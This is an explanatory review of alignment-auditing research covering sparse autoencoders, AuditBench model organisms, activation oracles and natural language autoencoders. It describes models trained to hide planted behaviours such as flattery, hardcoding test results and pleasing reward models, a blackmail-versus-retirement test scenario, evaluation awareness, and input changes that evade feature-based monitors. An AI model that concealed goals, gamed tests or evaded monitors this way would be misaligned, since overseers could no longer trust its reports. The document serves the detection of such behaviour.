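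Many features can share one label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found that 101 shared the label "plural nouns". Some overlap is natural, since the features came from two models and many layers. But the experts' notes show that some of these features responded mainly in algebra or scientific writing, and the shared label leaves out that context.

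The scores don't reliably catch such problems. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01% of tokens. In a test of 1,000 random tokens, there is a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the feature is never active, in which case the test couldn't expose a label that mentions only Socrates. A red team may care most about rare features.

A high automated interpretability score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs often scored about as well on models with random weights as on trained ones. Natural language autoencoders write whole sentences instead of short labels, but those sentences can be false.

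### Do "reasoning" features respond to reasoning?

The labels that matter most to a red team, such as "deception", describe complex behaviour. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested one such label, "reasoning", in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Researchers often find "reasoning" features by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and keeping the features whose activations differ most between the two. But step-by-step solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "let", so a feature that detects only those words would show a difference.

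Ma and colleagues took the top 100 candidates in each of 22 configurations, which varied the model, layer and dataset. For each candidate, they inserted a few of the tokens that activated it most into ordinary text and calculated

d = (average strength with the tokens − average strength without them) ÷ standard deviation

If the tokens raise the average from 1.0 to 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.5, then d is 0.8, which counts as a large effect. In each configuration, the tokens set off between 45% and 90% of the candidates, counting effects as small as 0.2. In the 14 main configurations, between 23% and 66% of the candidates showed a large effect.

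The researchers then examined 248 of the remaining candidates from those 14 configurations. Gemini 3 Pro guessed which pattern each feature detected, wrote texts with that pattern but no reasoning, and reworded real reasoning to avoid it. None qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

The test was demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. No feature passed, so it is unclear what a passing feature would look like. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model may spread its reasoning over many features, which a test of single features would miss.

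The sparsity penalty may help explain the result. Suppose a reasoning text adds 1 to the direction for "wait" and 0.1 to each of 100 other directions, all at right angles. The 100 small additions together have the same length as the large one, because √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. The penalty λ‖z‖₁ lowers every strength by λ/2 and sets anything smaller to zero. With λ = 0.4, "wait" keeps a strength of 0.8 and the other 100 fall to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised SAE, and a similar result for TopK.

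A red team could run the same two checks on a "deception" feature by adding words typical of deception to honest text and rewording deceptive text to avoid them. Steering provides a different kind of evidence. Adding the direction of the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o made the model misbehave, so the evidence for that feature goes beyond its label.

### Would another SAE find the same feature?

Even an accurate label may describe something specific to one SAE. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how many features of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens reappear in SAEs trained on less data. They counted a feature as a strict match only if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. The table shows the share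 of strict matches for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK, and ReLU is the older design with a penalty.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the full version, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same features. Looser matches can be misleading. In one such pair, one feature was labeled as medical topics such as cancer, and the other as mathematical expressions and code.

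Features can also change when only the random starting point differs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. Many features came back in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features often responded to punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions.

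That is not fully reassuring, because the most important features can be unstable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked GPT-2's features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. Of the top 50, an average of 47 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A few extremely large activation values caused this by putting most of the variation along a single direction, which each SAE rebuilt from a different set of features.

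Delisle and Tan then trained SAEs with this direction removed and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features now recurred. Across whole dictionaries, still only 44% to 68% of features recurred, so a red team would benefit from looking for an important feature in a second SAE before relying on it as evidence.

A feature's reading can be fragile even within one SAE. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that tiny, carefully chosen changes to inputs often altered which concepts the SAE appeared to detect, while barely changing the model's own activations. An attacker might use such changes to evade a monitor that relies on features.

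### Recognising a feature without naming it

Some of these problems come from insisting on a label. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, ICLR 2026) proposes calling a feature interpretable if people can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't, even if nobody describes what the texts share.

In their test, a person reads five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and picks the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves with 105 features from a small language model and were right 64% of the time, or 78% for the texts that activated the features most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features correlated closely with theirs (0.83), so a language model could take the test on many more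 features.

The results show that people can recognise a feature without first writing a label, but not that many recognisable features are impossible to name. Features that did well on the intruder test also tended to have labels that scored well, with a correlation of 0.77 under one scoring method and 0.48 under another. Because the intruder is usually unrelated to the other texts, a person could spot it from a surface cue like "wait", so the test doesn't show whether a feature tracks reasoning or only the words that go with it.

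Testers may find a feature that is far more active in a new agent's transcripts than in its predecessor's, and be able to pick out examples of it without agreeing on a name. They can still sort all the transcripts by the feature's strength and read the top ones. They can also produce new test cases from examples alone. Tian and colleagues gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, without describing the feature, and asked for ten more like them. In early trials, adding an automatic label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

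If the feature comes from the agent's own activations, the testers can steer the agent by strengthening or weakening it. If the agent deletes more files when the feature is stronger and fewer when it is weaker, they have evidence that the feature affects deletion, even if they can't label it. They could also train a new word on the examples and ask the agent what the word means, but they would need to check that description as they would any other.

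Researchers can compare a feature across SAEs without naming it, by measuring the effect of removing it. Li (2026) did this for image models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. In 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and SAE size, removing a feature's closest match in a second SAE had nearly the same effect as removing the feature itself.

None of these steps shows whether the pattern is dangerous. To judge that, the testers have to describe what the agent did in the transcripts and what damage followed. A developer can act on "The agent deleted a colleague's backups" even if nobody ever finds a good name for the feature that led to it.

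## Which tools uncover a behaviour planted on purpose?

A tester may never find out that a description of a model's behaviour is wrong, because real models don't come with a list of their flaws. Researchers therefore train some models, called model organisms, to have a known flaw, so that they can check whether a search finds it. *AuditBench* uses 56 such models to measure how often an auditing agent, itself a language model, identifies the flaw with different tools.

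### Planting a behaviour and hiding it

Each model has one of 14 behaviours. The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. Another, when given an impossible programming problem, writes the expected test results into its code and presents this as a complete solution.

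The two ways of planting a behaviour are:

- Transcripts: the model trains on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- Documents: the model trains on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. It sees descriptions of the behaviour instead of examples.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers therefore had a language model extract confessions, rewrote the answers to remove them, and trained the models further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) does this and also trains the model away from the original confessions, which works better.

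The auditing agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if an LLM judge decides that any of the ten is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model with each tool, so each overall success rate is based on 896 runs (56 models × 16 runs).

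The black-box tools are:

- Prefilling: the agent writes the first words of the target's answer, such as "my real goal is to", and the target continues.
- User sampling: the target writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Its training against confession may not carry over to this role.
- Text completion: the target continues a piece of plain text, with no conversation around it.
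- Scaffolded versions of these three: a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, following a hint from the agent if there is one, and the tool returns all the results together.
- Petri: the agent can read 50 conversations that another auditing model has already held with the target, based on prewritten scenarios.

The white-box tools are:

- Steering: the tool shows the target's normal answer beside a steered one. One version steers with a vector for honesty, and another with a vector derived from prefills that draw out confessions.
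- Logit lens: this turns an activation from a middle layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped computing there.
- Sparse autoencoder: the agent receives the labels of features that are active while the target reads a fixed set of questions.
- Activation oracle: a language model trained to answer questions about activations describes them in plain English.

### What helped the agent

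| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Prefilling, user sampling and text completion made almost no difference on their own, but they were the three best tools when a helper model wrote the inputs.

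The gains depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time after SFT and 82.6% after KTO on models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0% and the four training groups are the same size, so it must have averaged only about 31% on models trained on transcripts. A model trained on documents about its own flaw will presumably write similar documents when it completes text, but few real flaws will come from training on such documents.

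The white-box tools also helped in one group and hurt in others. The table shows how the five tools' average success rate differed from that of chat alone, counting the two kinds of steering as separate tools.

| How the researchers trained the target | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|
| Documents, then SFT | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Transcripts, then SFT | Less than 1 point |
| Documents, then KTO | −3.5 points |
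| Transcripts, then KTO | −3.8 points |

These changes nearly cancel out when averaged over all the models. Activation oracles and prefill steering were the strongest white-box tools, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit in any group.

The models trained on transcripts and then with KTO were the hardest group, with an average success rate of 22.2% across tools. Nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a real model with a real flaw, so a tool that works only on the easiest group could give developers false confidence.

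### Two behaviours that chat rarely found

One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when the user asks about specific legislation. In the version trained on documents and then with SFT, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs. The active SAE features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed.

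But other tools did better. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The researchers had used this model and 11 others to choose settings for their tools, so the result may overstate how well the tools would do on a new model.

Another behaviour is to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while answering everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through chat alone, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on transcripts, both after SFT. When the target wrote users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies.

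This tool is black-box, but the crucial idea, "the user works at Anthropic", came from the target's own output, and nobody had put it on a list of things to test. Scaffolded text completion can work the same way. The fact that black-box tools did better is therefore weak evidence for starting from a human list. Petri, which depends most on such a list, did worse than chat alone.

The comparison also put the white-box tools at a disadvantage. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle could only read activations from 50 fixed prompts, such as "What are you not allowed to say?" Questions like this don't create a situation where a model would flatter Anthropic's staff. The agent couldn't change these prompts, though it could give the scaffolded tools a hint and request new inputs.

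Human vocabulary also affected which SAE features the agent saw. To reduce noise, the researchers had a language model score each group of features and told it to reject groups about the assistant's communication style. Some planted behaviours, such as flattery and growing steadily more peppy, are communication styles, so the filter may have removed some of the best evidence for them.

### Why good evidence did not become good guesses

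The researchers also judged the tools' outputs without the agent. They asked a language model that knew the planted behaviour whether each output pointed to it. Some tools that did well on these tests failed to help the agent. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap and offers three explanations.

The agent often didn't use good tools, or used them badly. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often wrote an opening that the target would have produced anyway. A helper model that automatically writes 100 varied inputs avoids both problems.

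Some tools also misled the agent. Under honesty steering, targets often falsely reported misbehaviour, and the agent spent its time following these leads.

Petri caused a similar problem through its scenarios. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. An auditing model then plays the users, simulates any tools the target calls, and can go back and try a different reply. Finally, a judge scores the conversation. For the benchmark, the researchers ran 106 standard seeds three times on each target and gave the agent the 50 conversations that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

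Many of those seeds give the target a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage. After reading the summaries, the agent tested the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its tests to check ideas from Petri, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself, an idea it almost never considered otherwise.

Petri's effect differed between behaviours. With it, the agent noticed more often that a model agreed with users even when they were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but less often that a model withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

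Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, including some about collusion between agents. It advises seed writers to brainstorm widely, draw on real incidents and revise each seed after reading the conversations it produces. A broader collection would probably have helped here, but someone still has to think of every seed.

The agent's remaining difficulty was turning evidence into the right hypothesis. For the model that writes test results into its code, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating. The agent also misread evidence in plain English. Petri's summaries of the increasingly peppy model described its rising enthusiasm, which the agent took for sycophancy.

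A stronger agent might make fewer of these mistakes. But judging whether a clue fits a known behaviour is easier than coming up with the hypothesis, so a tool can look excellent to a judge who already knows the answer and still be of little use in an audit.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

The search is much easier when the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

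- A word-game model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- A second model obeys an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but won't reveal what the instruction was.
- A third model answers as if it knows the user's gender, but denies knowing it.

A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret from one conversation and the output of one tool. When the conversation was a direct question and the target's reply, black-box tools worked best. With either of two such tools, prefilling an answer with words like "My secret is" or having the target write the user's side, the smaller model guessed right more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Nearly every method failed on the word game.

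The logit lens and SAEs usually improved on reading the reply alone, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using the secret, in which case its activations may not contain it. White-box tools did better in ordinary conversations where the model had to use the secret. Raw words from the activations helped more than SAE feature labels, which were often too broad.

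Both of Kempf and colleagues' model-diffing pipelines failed on the model that assumes the user is a woman. Here, though, the researchers told the auditor that the model knew the user's gender, so the auditor only had to choose between two answers. The high success rate therefore shows that an auditor can confirm a suspected behaviour, but not that it could find one without the hint.

### Asking questions about activations

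An activation oracle lets an auditor ask a question without first choosing a feature or a list of words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by training a copy of the target model to accept activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains placeholders followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method changes the activation h at each placeholder to

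h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is an activation from the target and ‖v‖ is its length. This scales v to the same length as h before adding it. If h has length 5 and v is (6, 8), which has length 10, the method adds (3, 4).

The training data had about a million examples. Some asked about the target's system prompt, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked the oracle to predict the words before or after the text that produced the activations. None of the activations came from a fine-tuned model, so finding a planted secret required the oracle to go well beyond its training.

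On the secret-keeping models, the oracle recovered the encoded instruction 59% of the time and the secret word 21% of the time. The best earlier white-box results were 52% and 4%, respectively. The oracle also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret.

An oracle can also give a right answer for the wrong reason. If it reports that a model is "working on algebra", it may have only recovered the equation's text from the activation and guessed the topic, as anyone reading the conversation could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and finds that it explains many apparent successes. The oracles tested there often gave answers too vague to check, and invented details when pressed to be specific.

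Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to fix these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They trained the oracle on questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning, using only questions whose answers weren't given away by the text so far. They also let it read several layers at once. Together with two smaller changes, this raised the score on their own benchmark, where zero means chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. They call the capability gains marginal, although the oracle became easier to use. It still often hallucinates.

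Asking repeatedly helps to filter out made-up answers. On the word game, the original answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers and kept a result only if at least 80% agreed. The results they kept were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases produced one. A red team could use this method to decide which leads to follow.

### What planting a behaviour does to the test

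Activations can also look more useful than they are, because training a model on one narrow subject leaves an unusually clear trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms and calculated

δⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

for each of the first five tokens j in 10,000 ordinary web texts. They then converted these differences into words and also used them to steer the model. One model had trained only on lists of numbers that made it fond of cats. The words from its activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", even though the web texts had nothing to do with cats.

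An agent based on GPT-5 used this information to guess what each model had trained on. It could also send a limited number of prompts to each model and its original version.

| What the agent had | Found the broad purpose | Also found many of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences alone | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

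Minder and colleagues warn against reading this result as a decisive win for activations. When every training example shares a subject, a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. Removing the trace supported this explanation, since it made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two of those three better at predicting ordinary text.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. When half the data was ordinary text, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad purpose of the training. In one small model, though, adding ordinary text also weakened the false belief the researchers were trying to plant. General training as a chat assistant left little or no trace.

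Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem. In an early draft, they trained two of their model types without any unrelated conversations, and white-box tools did unrealistically well on the word game. They fixed this by adding ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related data.

The trace may also explain part of the pattern in *AuditBench*. Half of the transcripts used to plant behaviours were ordinary conversations, and white-box tools barely helped on the models trained on them. The tools did help on models trained on documents about a single behaviour, but only after SFT and not after KTO, so the mixture of training data can't be the whole explanation.

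Planted behaviours also favour searches that start from words. In *AuditBench*, every behaviour began as a short English description. Language models turned that description into training data, and the judge compared the agent's guesses with the same description, so the benchmark could not include a failure that nobody can describe briefly. Some tests help the agent further by telling it what type of behaviour to look for. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used the same kind of agent to find hidden preferences, such as a liking for owls or Fanta. It told the agent to look for a bias of this type, but not what the bias favoured.

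This scoring leaves out behaviours that training introduces by accident. *AuditBench* used a language model to read 11,060 transcripts and report any behaviour that hadn't been planted. It found that many KTO models continued past the end of their answers and wrote the user's reply. The cause was a mistake in an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. Correcting the data and retraining the models reduced the rate of this behaviour in the worst case from 66.3% to 0.6%, and *AuditBench* repeated all its experiments.

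An auditing agent that reported this fault would have received no credit because the fault wasn't the planted behaviour. The search that found it used only the model's outputs and didn't target a particular failure, so the search was black-box and largely bottom-up.

The benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms either. An agent with one right guess and nine wrong ones scores the same as an agent that is certain of the answer, and every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour to find. In the 2026 paper *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, an auditor read 50 answers from an ordinary Llama 70B model with no planted behaviour, and concluded that nothing was hidden only 8% of the time. It typically reported a secret goal of maximising user engagement. When a different system prompt told the model to be honest, the auditor still raised a false alarm about half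 the time.

### From planted behaviours to natural ones

A method that does well on planted behaviours may not find flaws that arise in ordinary training. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested part of this problem in *Introspection Adapters*. They planted hundreds of known behaviours in copies of a model and trained a small add-on, or adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. They then attached the adapter to models with behaviours it had not been trained on.

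With this adapter, the auditing agent succeeded on 59% of runs on *AuditBench*, compared with 53% for the next-best tool at the time. Scaffolded text completion scores 58.0% in the benchmark's current version, so the adapter's lead may have mostly disappeared. On a separate model with a hidden aim of pleasing its reward model, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours but never the hidden aim.

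The adapter works best when there is an earlier version of the model without the flaw. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two behaviours planted after they had trained the adapter, and the models described the behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviours were already present in the model used to train the adapter, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. A flaw that develops during a model's main training would be closer to this harder case, since there may be no version without the flaw to train the adapter on.

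Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, went further and tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Their method trains a model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour, but updates only a small, randomly chosen share of its trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily. They measure this with

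R = (behaviour score after limited training) / (behaviour score after full training)

where a value near 1 means that limited training had almost the full effect.

The researchers tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. Their ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this, and an earlier study had found it only through a large search over prompts. When they updated 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search had not found in this model.

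The tester doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour to use the method. In another experiment, it told five models with hidden behaviours apart from clean versions of the same models, which ten prefilling and role-play attacks had failed to do. But Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other tools in a realistic audit, and every suspected behaviour needs its own examples and training runs.

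## When do activations reveal what a model does not say?

Kane and colleagues' method needs a suspected behaviour to start from. But an auditor may notice many odd behaviours without knowing what connects them, because a model's answers show the effects of a motive but not the motive itself. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model with a hidden motive in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and later studies have used it to test whether the motive can be found in the model's activations.

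### One motive behind dozens of habits

The model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tries to please reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human raters. The researchers first trained Haiku on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and some are harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

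They held back the other five biases to test whether the model had learned a general aim or only 47 separate habits. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B, and that model also acted on biases it had not been trained to exhibit.

Four teams of researchers investigated the original model without knowing its objective. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

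In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to an auditing agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

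*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. The first SAE may have mainly given the agents an indirect way to search for the incriminating text. That may not work in a real audit, where such text could be extremely rare or no particular documents could be responsible.

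Sheshadri and colleagues found a partial exception. They used an SAE trained on the original Llama's activations in ordinary chats to examine the 20 features most active at the start of their model's answers. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the documents about the Oxford study.

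In the original Llama, however, that feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor would have learned very little from its usual label. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an audit and are unsure whether the feature would have helped. Prompting was no more useful, because once the model had been trained to resist questioning, it almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

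### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's dictionary with ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models that both begin as copies of the model under study:

- The activation verbaliser receives one activation, in place of a token in its prompt, and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs.
- The activation reconstructor reads only that explanation and tries to rebuild the activation.

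Training minimises the loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the explanation and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose that there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 from it. If the NLA rebuilds them as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so

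FVE = 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64

Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, needed because an untrained verbaliser has never seen an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The verbaliser learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. This brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

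The second stage is reinforcement learning. In the open-model version, the verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation, each with the reward −‖h − AR(z)‖². The update makes higher-reward explanations more likely, and a penalty helps keep the text readable, while the reconstructor learns from the new explanations to reduce its error. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports 0.712 for the public versions on held-out text.

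The verbaliser gets the same prompt every time, and nobody has to label an activation or decide what to ask about it. But an activation oracle can pick up a hint from the auditor's question.

To test whether the explanations describe something the model uses, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation already contained that word at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed the explanation to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and steered the model with the difference. With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time and some of the new lines were garbled.

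### Finding the motive without the documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the hidden-objective model. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that contained nothing about the Oxford study, and gave them to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent won if its report established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. A report that only listed strange habits did not count as a win.

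According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents that had other interpretability tools but no NLA. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

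The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. It helped them explain the behaviours they had already seen.

If each run has a 12% chance of producing a correct report, ten independent runs would have a 72% chance (1 − 0.88¹⁰) of producing at least one. The auditor would still have to work out which of the ten reports were correct.

The researchers also had advantages that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. They read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but never reward models. The researchers also adjusted the grading to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This is reasonable, but it means the win rates aren't comparable with Bricken and colleagues'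 13%.

The NLA may also have inherited information about the Oxford study, because it began as a copy of the model trained on the documents. An explanation that names the study could therefore come partly from what the verbaliser inherited. This is still useful evidence in an audit, since the information came from the model under investigation, but it doesn't show that the idea was active when the model wrote the recipe.

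A plain search worked well when agents had access only to the pretraining text. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA was almost a distraction. Agents with the full training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. Adding an NLA helped these agents.

### Does the model think it is being tested?

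Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Developers usually detect this awareness when the model mentions a test in its reasoning, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to retire it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned in its reasoning that the scenario might be a test. But the NLA's explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

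To measure this across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A language model then judged whether any explanation referred to a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 97% of them.

| Transcripts | Share with NLA-measured awareness |
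|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Spoken awareness of being tested exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test. Both of the flagged Claude Code sessions were about designing evaluations.

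These percentages depend heavily on the rule that a transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 explanations mentions a test. If each explanation independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, 26% of transcripts would count as aware (1 − 0.994⁵⁰). If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, those errors alone would make about 5% of transcripts count. Explanations from the same transcript aren't independent, but the example shows why 26% doesn't mean that the model thinks about tests 26% of the time.

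Since nobody can observe what the model really believes, the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction when they changed the situation:

- They compared evaluations with real use. Awareness was generally higher on the evaluations.
- They steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and on a matching prompt that didn't mention this. Steering towards testing raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.
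- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise.

The comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts both change the text the model reads, so an NLA that only described the text's format could produce the same pattern. One explanation counted as aware because it contained "Consistent with swebench task format". Steering avoids this problem by keeping the prompt the same, but it shows only that the NLA can report the idea of a test after researchers add it to the activations. These checks support comparisons between evaluations better than they support any single percentage.

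The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model stated it. The 50 tokens rarely fell on the short passage where the model mentioned a test, and even the explanations of neighbouring tokens showed no sign of it.

Simpler methods might also work, such as asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, or training a probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA to a follow-up question because the question might prompt a thought the model didn't have during the conversation, and the model might not answer honestly.

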